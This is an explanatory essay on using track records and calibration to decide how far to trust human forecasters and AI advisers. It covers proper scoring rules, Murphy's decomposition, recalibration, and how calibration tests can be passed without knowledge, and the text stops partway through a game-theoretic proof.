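# Using calibration and track records to judge trust in forecasters and AI advisers under regime change

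## The argument from a good record to trust

Judging a forecaster by a track record means comparing past predictions with what happened and using the result to decide how far to believe the next one. Investors do this when they look up a fund's past returns, and voters do it when they remember which pollster predicted the last election correctly. People now judge AI advisers the same way. The method relies on an inference with three premises, each of which can be false.

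Suppose a buyer at a food importer must decide by the end of the month whether to lock in a year's supply of rice at today's price. The right choice depends on whether a large exporting country will ban rice exports before 1 October. She has never studied that country's farm politics and has no time to start. A consultant who has followed the country's trade ministry for twenty years puts the chance of a ban at 70%. Her other adviser, a language model, puts it at 40%. A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions. It can produce a figure and a page of reasons on almost any subject within seconds.

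Many people are in her position. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe people taking advice from AI assistants on matters from medical diagnoses to relationship conflicts. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dependence" for the situation of users who cannot verify a system's answers themselves and must go by what they can observe, such as its past performance and how it communicates.

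Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the choice between two such advisers the novice/2-experts problem. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

The first four help the buyer, but less than she might hope. Much of what an expert says in argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. She can still notice who answers objections quickly and smoothly, but a well-coached witness does that too, and a language model is fluent whether or not it is right. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, warns that such systems may supply invented logic or citations to support an answer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently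 than ever* (2026) reports that errors may be getting rarer but are still worded very confidently. Agreement among experts helps only if they reached their views with some independence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. Credentials rest on the judgment of other experts, so they raise the same difficulty. Evidence of bias is often easy to find, but it does not help when both advisers have an interest in the answer or neither does.

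Goldman thinks the track record may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. Someone ignorant of a field can check an expert's predictions, he argues, by waiting to see what happens. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Likewise, by October the buyer will know about the export ban as surely as the consultant does. She will never share the consultant's reasons for saying 70%, but a run of past successes would give her grounds to think those reasons were good.

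### The terms

A *probability forecast* is a stated chance, such as 70%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. "A ban is a serious possibility" is not a probability forecast because it gives no numerical chance or date. A *settled question* is a forecasting question whose outcome is known. An adviser's *track record* consists of past forecasts on settled questions, with their scores.

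*Calibration* is agreement between stated chances and frequencies. When a well-calibrated consultant gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If the consultant gives a ban a 70% chance and no ban comes, that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it left a 30% chance of no ban. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), "trust calibration" has a different meaning, which is adjusting one's trust in a model to fit its actual performance. The buyer is trying to adjust her trust in this way, and the consultant's calibration is one piece of evidence she can use.

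A *reliable statistical adviser* is one whose claims are true at a known rate on a known class of questions, whatever the reasons behind them. The buyer could treat the consultant this way by ignoring the talk about who influences the minister and noting only that, on export bans, events the consultant rates at 70% happen about seven times in ten.

Some philosophers would want more than that before speaking of trust. Pritchard, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is an unsafe source (roughly, one whose claims could easily have been false), so trusting it does not give us knowledge. That may be right about knowledge, but the buyer has to bet on rice, and for that it is enough that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

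A *confabulation* is a specific, fluent and confident answer that has no basis in what the adviser knows. Published definitions differ on whether the answer must also be wrong. NIST applies the word to erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence, and also to output that strays from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* requires answers to be wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that sets the chance element in a model's output. In its example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, although the instructions are identical. The paper distinguishes confabulation from lying and from misconceptions that a model picked up in training.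 *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead emphasises answering without enough knowledge to support the answer.

This last approach works best for forecasts. A model that names the right variant on one try and the wrong one on the next had no better grounds the first time. What happens in October can't make a 40% chance of a ban true or false, so a definition based on falsehood doesn't apply. The important question is whether the adviser based the 40% on anything it knows. People confabulate too, so the same question applies to the consultant's 70%.

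A *regime* is a period, or a set of questions, in which the process linking evidence to outcomes stays the same. Suppose that for ten years the ministry has banned exports whenever the domestic price of rice passed a certain level. Those ten years form one regime, and a new minister with a different rule would begin another.

### The three premises

With these terms the inference is short.

1. The adviser's past forecasts scored well.
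2. The score measures knowledge, and not luck, copying or a trick.
3. The next question comes from the same process as the past ones.

Conclusion: believe the adviser to the degree the record shows.

The phrase "to the degree" means that the buyer can trust an adviser partially, rather than only accept or reject the advice. If bans followed about 70% of the time when the consultant said 70%, she can take the new figure at face value. If they followed only half the time, she should read it as closer to 50%. Forecasts can be scored in several ways, but the argument has the same structure under all of them.

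Premise 1 concerns only the past, but it still fails whenever people assume a good record that nobody has checked. A man may be known in his family for predicting the last housing crash, though nobody has counted the crashes he predicted that never happened. People make the same assumption about public experts. Writing for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a "sanguine view" that pundits who reach the opinion pages must have good records, because competition would otherwise have weeded them out. Sceptics answer that the media care less about reasoned debate than about pleasing an audience, in which case fame might even go with worse forecasts. Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally be able to find out experts' records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look them up.

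Premise 2 fails in an old story about a stockbroker. In the version told by RealClearMarkets' *Pundits, Coin Tosses & Typing Monkeys* (2011), a struggling broker buys a mailing list of 10,000 people. He sends half of them a newsletter saying that a certain stock will rise, and the other half one saying that it will fall. A month later he drops the 5,000 who received the wrong tip, splits the rest in two and repeats the process with another stock. After four months, 625 people have seen four correct calls in a row. SAS's *The Forecasting Savant* (2014) describes the same scheme using emails about elections, ending with a request for money.

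The story is probably best read as a parable. According to Breaking Nasdaq's *The Baltimore Stockbroker Parable*, Ellenberg, a mathematician who has written about the scheme, knows of no real case. Each of the 625 has seen a real and perfect record but doesn't know how many people were on the list at the start. Chance can produce similar records without any fraud, because there are thousands of investment funds and some will have long winning runs whatever their managers know.

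A success is more likely to be luck when the question has few possible answers. Goldman points out that a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed it, whereas someone guessing on a yes-or-no question has a fair chance of being right. Most probability forecasts concern yes-or-no questions, so the buyer learns very little from one success on an export ban. She needs a good many before she can dismiss luck as a serious explanation.

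A forecaster can also earn a good record by copying an accurate source. If the language model has been repeating the odds on a betting market, its record is real and may well continue for as long as the market does. But the buyer could have read those odds herself, and the record gives her no reason to consult the model about a question that has no market.

Premise 3 can fail even when the adviser has done nothing wrong. A colleague who has driven the same road to work for fifteen years can predict the travel time to within a few minutes. If a bridge on that road closes, the prediction will be wrong, even though the colleague's knowledge of the usual route was genuine. American fund advertisements have long had to warn that past performance does not indicate future results, though Recht (2026), in *Every Day You See One More Card*, remarks that nobody believes the warning, including managers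 and customers. More seriously, Recht points out that anyone who turns past frequencies into future odds assumes that past and future events are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. The astronomer Edmond Halley made this assumption when he compared the numbers of people aged 25 and 26 in a population and concluded that the odds of a 25-year-old living another year were about 80 to 1. His calculation works for next year's 25-year-olds if they die at the same rate, but it would fail in a plague year.

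In the 1970s, the United States moved from fixed to floating exchange rates, which the course notes *Exchange Rate Forecasting* call a huge change in policy. Someone who had forecast "no change" every year under fixed rates could have had a superb record when the switch made it useless. Investors disagree about milder cases. In Resonanz Spotlight's investor podcast episode *The Museum Exhibit*, one speaker argues that fund records from before 2020 are actively misleading for many strategies because managers built them while interest rates were falling. The other argues that these records are still necessary context.

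The adviser can change too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers keep adjusting AI systems after release by training them further and connecting them to new sources of facts. A product's record from last year may therefore belong to a different system from the one now offered under the same name.

Evidence for the first two premises is not evidence for the third. For example, a thousand accurate predictions about the drive to work don't show whether the bridge will be open tomorrow. If the third premise fails, the adviser may still be right, but the record is no longer a reason for the buyer to expect it.

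### Why some domains are hard to test

A weather forecaster who states the chance of rain every evening can check each forecast by the following night, and has several hundred results within two years. Few advisers work under such conditions. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, conclude that evaluating an expert's intuitive judgment requires asking how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had enough chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set a stricter requirement for learning from experience. They say that feedback must be immediate and accurate, and that it can be accurate only where the task itself is predictable. These are conditions for acquiring skill, but anyone who wants to check that skill needs many of the same outcomes, so a shortage of them limits both what the expert can learn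 and how well a client can judge the expert.

Sometimes there are too few outcomes to judge by. Collins, in *Expertise*, asks how many chances a manager is likely to get in a career to learn from clear feedback on a merger. The rice buyer has a similar problem if the exporting country has imposed three bans in thirty years. Even a consultant who foresaw all three has only three hits, and a cautious client would also want to know how many bans the consultant predicted that never came.

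In other domains, outcomes arrive too late to help people decide whether to trust a forecast. Halley worked out from three sightings, roughly 76 years apart, that a comet would return. According to Recht, astronomers were uniformly convinced by 1835, after it had come back twice more. By then Halley had been dead for over ninety years. Today's client faces much the same problem with forecasts about the climate in 2080 or the solvency of a pension scheme in forty years, because she has to act long before anyone can check them.

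A vague claim can never be shown right or wrong. The blog (Roughly) Daily notes that the most prominent warnings of our time rarely come with dates. One of its examples is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for humanity's self-destruction. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* resets the clock once a year, and it currently stands at 85 seconds to midnight. Short of the catastrophe itself, it is hard to think of an event in a given year that would count for or against that setting. Vagueness also protects advisers, because a consultant who says that a ban "cannot be ruled out" can claim good judgment whether or not the ban comes.

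The last difficulty arises when the advice changes the outcome. A health officer warns of an epidemic, people stay at home, and the epidemic fades, so the warning looks like a false alarm. Or a respected analyst says that a bank will probably fail, and depositors may then withdraw their money and cause the failure. In the rice market, importers who hear the consultant's 70% might rush to buy, push up the price inside the exporting country and so provoke the ban. In each case the score reflects both the forecast's accuracy and its effect, and the two are very hard to separate afterwards. Acting on advice can also remove the evidence needed to judge it. An employer who turns down a candidate on a recruiter's word never learns how that candidate would have done. Collins observes that recruiters and admissions officers do not usually see how even the people they chose turn out.

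The shortage creates a further problem for judging AI advisers. Jones and colleagues point out that in many domains where people rely on these systems, there may be no timely feedback on whether the advice was correct. A client can fall back on a record from another domain. If she cannot score the model on export bans, she can look at how it did on elections, central bank decisions or football matches, which provide many results, often within weeks. That may be the best evidence available, but trusting the model on that basis depends almost entirely on the third premise, since she has to assume that whatever made it good at questions that resolve quickly will also work on one that resolves slowly.

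## How probability forecasts are scored

Whichever record the buyer uses, it is a list of percentages and outcomes, and she needs a way to judge how good the forecasts were. Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, each answered the same 100 questions about whether a country would restrict exports of some crop by a given date. In 30 of the 100 cases, the country did so.

A said 30% on every question. B said 10% on 60 of the questions, and the event happened in 6 of them. On the other 40, B said 60%, and the event happened in 24. C divided the questions as B did, but said 0% where B said 10% and 90% where B said 60%.

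A and B are both perfectly calibrated, and C is badly overconfident. Yet the buyer can use C's forecasts, but not A's, to judge which restrictions to worry about. Whether A or C ranks higher depends on how she scores them.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A's score is 0.21, the average of 30 events at 0.49 and 70 non-events at 0.09. The same calculation gives 0.15 for B and 0.192 for C, so C scores better than A even though C is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated.

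*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that forecasters were "playing the system" instead of reporting what they thought. His original version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every score. In his example it rained on 3 days out of 10, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42, twice A's 0.21. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each source uses.

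The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. Forecaster A averages 0.611 and B averages 0.464. C's average is infinite because C gave a probability of zero to six events that happened, and a single such event makes the average infinite. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explicitly allows an infinite penalty, but only when a forecaster has called an event impossible.

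If C had said 1% instead of 0%, C's logarithmic score would be 0.675 instead of infinite, but still worse than A's. C's Brier score would be 0.191, still better than A's. So the two scores rank A and C in opposite orders even when nobody claims certainty.

Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

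q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q. A consultant who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if she forecasts 70% and 0.25 if she forecasts 90%.

For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)),

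which is negative while p is below q and positive once p is above it. The expected score therefore falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards, so honesty is again the best policy.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the buyer averaged the gaps without squaring them. A consultant who believes 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 if they said 70% but only 0.30 if they said 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score. On the 100 questions, this score would put C first with 0.228, ahead of B with 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the equivalent "linear score", which is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. They call it improper despite its intuitive appeal. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed proper scores into a principled method of assessment during the 1970s.

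The reason two proper scores disagree about A and C is easiest to see in money. Suppose a restriction costs the buyer $50,000 if she has no contract, and a contract that protects her fully costs $20,000. Buying one makes sense when the chance of a restriction is above 40%. If she follows A, she never buys, and loses $1.5 million over the 100 cases. If she follows B or C, she buys 40 contracts and faces six restrictions without one, for a total cost of $1.1 million. C's exaggeration does no harm here, because she makes the same decision at 90% as at 60%, and at 0% as at 10%.

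If a contract instead costs only $2,500, she should buy whenever the chance is above 5%. If she follows A or B, she buys all 100 and spends $250,000. If she follows C, she skips the 60 cases marked 0% and her total comes to $400,000, so C is now the worst of the three.

A proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to adding up such losses over every possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery credit this result to Schervish. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0% and 100%. A buyer whose main decision is whether to buy cheap insurance against rare disasters therefore has good reason to look at the logarithmic score. But its infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens is probably too harsh for a buyer whose thresholds mostly lie in the middle.

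Gneiting and Raftery caution that results under either score are directly comparable only when forecasters answered exactly the same questions. If only 5 in 100 events come true, someone who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without any insight, which would look much better than B's 0.15. A common remedy is a *skill score*, which measures how much of the distance between a baseline and a perfect score the forecaster has covered. With A as the baseline, B covers 29% of it and C covers 9%. Skill scores make comparisons across sets of questions fairer, but they are generally not proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier version, the gain from misreporting one's beliefs shrinks as the number of questions grows.

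### Murphy's decomposition

In the same year Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to split the Brier score into parts that have separate causes. The proof of propriety above already contains most of the algebra. Take all the questions to which a forecaster gave the same chance p, and let f be the share of them that came true. Their average Brier score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

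The term (p − f)² is the group's calibration error. The term f(1 − f) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, and it would remain even if the forecaster had stated f exactly.

The next step is to average over all the groups, counting each in proportion to its number of questions. Let m be the share of all questions that came true, here 0.3. Since the group shares f average out to m, the average of f(1 − f) equals m(1 − m) minus the average of (f − m)². *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) reaches this step in one line from the law of total variance, the rule that total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. The result is

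Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − m)² + m(1 − m),

or, in words, calibration error minus discrimination plus the variance of the outcomes. (Meteorologists call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution".)

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variance of outcomes | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
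| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.464 |
| C | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 | infinite |

B and C have the same discrimination because they sorted the questions the same way. C's overconfidence worsens its score by 0.042, but the sorting improves it by 0.06, so C scores better than A.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms more simply, and the three forecasters illustrate the method. Replacing each of C's forecasts with the frequency that actually followed it changes 0% to 10% and 90% to 60%, which are B's forecasts. The score drops from 0.192 to 0.15, and this drop is C's calibration error. A, who knows only the overall rate, scores 0.21, and the gap between that and B's 0.15 is the discrimination.

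Siegert's version shows that discrimination is always measured against a baseline, and that the overall rate can be too easy to beat. He tested this on forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for numerical forecasts. Temperatures rose over the period, so the previous summer was a better guide to the next one than the long-run average. When he used a forecast based on the previous summer as the baseline instead of the average, discrimination fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees, which means that nearly half of it had come from a pattern anyone could have used.

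A very poor forecaster can also have a large discrimination term because, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, the term ignores direction. Someone who says 0% for every event that happens and 100% for every event that does not has separated them perfectly and gets the maximum discrimination of 0.21, but their calibration error and Brier score are both 1. A client who knew about the pattern could reverse each forecast and be right every time.

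Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way. He also showed that when two forecasters are calibrated and one's forecasts contain all the information in the other's, the better informed one does at least as well under every proper score. B's forecasts contain all the information in A's, because anyone who has B's list can reproduce A's by ignoring it and always saying 30%. The guarantee does not extend to uncalibrated forecasters, as the reversal between A and the softened C shows.

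### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* plots how often events happened against the chance the forecaster gave them. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A's single point, at 30%, and B's two points all lie on it. C has one point above the diagonal at the left and one below it at the right, the usual pattern of overconfidence. Brier presented the same information in a table for 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

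The forecasts from A, B and C are easy to plot because they use so few different probabilities. A forecaster who says 61%, 63% and 68% on different days may never repeat a number, so analysts usually group nearby forecasts into bins and count within each. The result can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the diagrams differed drastically.

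Dimitriadis and colleagues instead let the outcomes set the bins. An algorithm works up from the lowest forecast and merges neighbouring forecasts whenever it rained less often after the higher one. At Niamey, it put the European weather centre's forecasts between about 17% and 38% into one bin and those between about 40% and 81% into another. It rained 12.5% of the time in the first bin and 48% of the time in the second. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results would stray from it by chance. To draw the band, they assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. That would often be wrong for export restrictions, since one drought can set off several at once.

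Many researchers want a single number instead of a picture, and those in machine learning usually use *expected calibration error*. This is the average distance between the stated chance and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. A and B both score zero, and C scores 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18.

That figure depends on keeping C's two groups apart. If an analyst put all 100 forecasts into one bin, they would compare C's average forecast of 36% with a frequency of 30%. The error would shrink to 0.06 because the 0% forecasts, which were too low, would partly cancel the 90% forecasts, which were too high. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but not add to it.

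Because real data are limited, narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated consultant puts ten questions in a bin at 70%, exactly seven will come true only about a quarter of the time, and the observed frequency will miss 70% by 11 percentage points on average. Since the measure counts every miss as a positive distance, these chance misses add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier on samples of 200 cases, using the customary 15 bins. Across a million repetitions, the measured error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. They found this bias to be worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the measure overstates error most for the best-calibrated advisers.

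Bins with equal numbers of cases reduce the bias, as Roelofs and colleagues showed, but no method removes the difficulty entirely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without some assumption about the forecaster, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true squared calibration error. A buyer with a few dozen settled questions should therefore treat a reported calibration error of 5 or 10 points as weak evidence.

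Expected calibration error is also not a proper score. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, warns that uninformative models can trivially minimise it. A has minimised it this way. If the buyer paid forecasters by this measure, B would have no reason to do the extra work of sorting the questions.

### Recalibration after the fact

Once the buyer knows that events happen 10% of the time when C says 0%, and 60% of the time when C says 90%, she can adjust C's forecasts. This is called *recalibration*, which means using a rule to convert each figure a forecaster gives into one closer to the observed frequency.

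Platt scaling is the most common way to recalibrate AI forecasters' probabilities. It converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0, higher probabilities become positive and lower ones become negative. It then multiplies this number by a constant a, adds a constant b, and converts the result back into a probability. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, which helps an underconfident forecaster. If a is between 0 and 1, they move towards 50%, which helps an overconfident one. The constant b raises or lowers all the forecasts.

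C's forecasts of 0% are a problem even for Platt scaling, because their log odds are minus infinity and stay there when multiplied by any positive number. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) first raises any forecast below one in a million to one in a million. After such a step, Platt scaling could turn C into B exactly.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets a and b in the usual way, by finding the values that give the best logarithmic score on past questions whose answers are known. Without those answers, the buyer could not know whether to stretch or shrink C's forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* leaves every forecast unchanged until 150 outcomes are available.

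A correction for hedging can't safely be carried over from one forecaster to another, so it is worth waiting for enough outcomes to fit it to each one. Language models have a reputation for hedging towards 50%, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that Platt scaling and a related method improved accuracy by pushing forecasts towards 0% and 100%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed stretch to another set of AI forecasts, setting a to the square root of 3 without fitting it to their outcomes. This turns 70% into 81% and 40% into 33%. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

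One forecaster may need different corrections for different sets of questions. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The paper therefore tested a separate adjustment for each source. It warns that its estimates of the benefit may be too favourable, because the data used to fit the adjustments could include forecasts of the same question made on other dates.

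An extreme case of that problem arises with isotonic regression, the merging method that Dimitriadis and colleagues use for their diagrams. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that it leaves no calibration error on the data used to fit it, for any forecaster, even one who chose probabilities at random. If a vendor shows the buyer a well-calibrated record, she should ask whether the vendor recalibrated the forecasts before or after the outcomes in that record occurred.

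Recalibration also does very little to improve discrimination. It can change the probability attached to each of C's two groups, but it can't move a question from one group to the other. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven models, three with special training and four without. The Brier scores of the four untrained models improved by 0.077 to 0.102, a large change on this scale, but their ability to rank more likely outcomes above less likely ones barely changed. Even after recalibration, Claude Opus 5, one of the untrained models, scored 0.200, which is worse than the best trained model's 0.171. Poor translation of judgments into probabilities explained most of the untrained models' original deficit, but not the gap that remained.

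### When the best forecasts fail a calibration test

Better calibration did not always mean better accuracy when Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared models that forecast how much the price of S&P 500 futures would fluctuate the next day. Each model made 3,617 forecasts, covering January 2008 to January 2022. The forecasts were quantities, not probabilities, so they needed a different score, but lower is again better and the score splits into the same three parts.

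The HAR model, which uses price movements within each day, scored 1.775. The simpler GARCH model, which uses daily returns, scored 2.522. Dimitriadis and Puke then applied a standard calibration test, which fits a straight line to outcomes plotted against forecasts and checks whether the line matches the diagonal. GARCH passed with a p-value of 0.991. HAR failed with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a perfectly calibrated model would stray at least that far from the diagonal about once in a thousand tries.

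The decomposition explains how both results can be right. HAR's calibration error was 0.034, while GARCH's was zero to three decimals. But HAR scored 6.732 on discrimination, which measures how well forecasts separate calm days from turbulent ones, and GARCH scored 5.951. HAR's gain of 0.781 was much larger than its loss from miscalibration. With thousands of observations, a test can detect an error far too small to matter, and the p-value does not measure the error's size.

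This matters for banks, because regulators judge their risk models largely by calibration. A bank estimates, for example, a loss so large that only one day in a hundred should be worse. Historical simulation, the crudest method in the comparison, takes this threshold from the previous 250 trading days and is slow to react when a crisis begins. It had the worst score, 5.114 against 4.018 for HAR, yet it passed the calibration test that HAR and GARCH both failed. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that regulators may label the best forecasts invalid and accept the worst.

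The regulators have a stronger case than this suggests. Losses exceeded HAR's threshold on 2.3% of days, more than twice the target rate, and the historical method's on 1.3%. A bank that set its capital by HAR's figures would have run short too often. Recalibrating HAR on past losses can correct much of this problem, but recalibration can't make the historical method respond to a crisis any sooner. The historical method also failed two stricter tests, which check whether other information available at the time could have predicted its errors.

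A calibration test can also miss a difference between advisers who both do well on it. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional forecasters' predictions of American inflation with those of ordinary consumers over 154 quarters. The two groups had similar calibration, and the difference in their overall scores was not statistically significant. But the professionals had significantly better discrimination, and the data could not rule out that the consumers had none.

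If the rice buyer learns only that the consultant is well calibrated, she can take the 70% at face value on a question like the old ones, but she can't conclude that the consultant knows anything about the trade ministry. Forecaster A achieved perfect calibration by knowing only the overall rate of export restrictions. A forecaster may not need to know even that, since some strategies for passing calibration tests require no knowledge of the events.

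## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test

An informed forecaster, meaning one who knows the process that generates the outcomes, can expect to pass a calibration test. Dawid proved in 1982 that anyone who forecasts with the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated (recounted in Olszewski and Sandroni, *A Nonmanipulable Test*, 2009).

Foster and Vohra showed that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process behind the events can guarantee calibration, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. They had written up the result by 1991, and it appeared in 1998. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, says that several editors rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

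A simpler strategy illustrates the result when the buyer checks only whether a forecaster's average forecast matches the overall frequency of events. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe a forecaster who starts with 0%, then says 100% if the last event happened and 0% if it didn't. After T questions, the average forecast differs from the frequency by at most 1/T on any sequence. If events alternate, starting with one that happens, every forecast is wrong and the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the average forecast still equals the frequency after any even number of questions.

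A calibration test is stricter because it checks each stated chance separately. In this example, nothing forecast at 100% happened, so the forecaster fails.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

No deterministic rule for choosing forecasts can guarantee calibration. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the standard counterexample, which goes back to Dawid, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The observed frequency is then 100% for every forecast below 50% and 0% for every other forecast, so each forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Such a sequence exists for any deterministic rule because anyone who knows the rule and the history can work out the next forecast in advance.

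Randomising removes that possibility. Someone who knows the method still knows only the odds of each forecast, not which one the forecaster will draw. Foster and Hart give a method that they describe as simpler than any earlier one. Suppose a forecaster uses only five figures and has answered 40 questions about export bans, with these results:

| Forecast | Times used | Bans that followed | Frequency | Error (points) |
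|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 25% | +25 |
| 25% | 10 | 4 | 40% | +15 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | −10 |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% | −25 |
| 100% | 8 | 6 | 75% | −25 |

The error is the frequency minus the forecast. If any figure had an error of zero, the forecaster would use that one next. Otherwise the error must be positive at 0% and negative at 100%, because bans can't happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. The error must therefore change from positive to negative between two neighboring figures on the list, in this case 25% and 50%.

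The forecaster picks one of those two figures at random, choosing 25% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. These odds balance the two errors, because 0.4 × 15 equals 0.6 × 10.

If a ban follows, the record at 25% gets worse if the forecaster drew that figure, because too many bans had already followed it, but the record at 50% improves if the forecaster drew 50%. If no ban follows, the effects are reversed. On average the harm and the benefit almost cancel. The small harm left over is the same whether or not the ban comes, and it shrinks as the figures on the list get closer together. Each new use of a figure also spreads its old error over more forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration error ends up no larger than half the spacing between figures, which is 12.5 points on this list and 5 points for a forecaster who uses every multiple of 10%.

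The forecaster never looked at harvests, prices or the minister. Foster and Hart think "backcasting" would be a better word for this than "forecasting", because it only repairs the past record.

The forecaster must keep the draw secret until the outcome is known. If the ministry could see the figure first, it could impose a ban exactly when the figure was below 50%. That would matter in a market where importers and officials react to published forecasts. Foster and Hart avoid the problem with a softer test that treats 49.9% and 50.1% as nearly the same forecast. A fixed rule can pass this test even when everyone sees the forecast in advance.

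*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, derives a fixed rule of this kind from a betting game. A sceptic bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, and if he gets rich, he has shown the forecasts to be poor. Before each forecast, he announces how much he would stake at every possible probability, where a positive stake is a bet that the event will happen and a negative stake is a bet that it won't. The stake must change smoothly with the probability. If it is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 100%, and if it is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0%. Otherwise it must be zero somewhere, and the forecaster names that probability. The sceptic therefore never gains anything. Since a calibration check can be rewritten as a betting strategy, this gives a forecaster who passes the check on any data. On Dawid's hostile sequence, the forecaster names figures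 closer and closer to 50%, and a sceptic whose stakes can't jump at exactly 50% can't profit.

### The proof from game theory

Hart's proof shows why a method has to exist, though it doesn't produce one. He treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who decides each day whether it rains, possibly by rolling dice. Hart first supposes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's plan and so can announce the true chance of rain, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true chance lies between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck adds an expected error of at most 5 points, so it rains on between 60% and 80% of them. So for every plan, the forecaster has a reply with a calibration error of at most 10 points.

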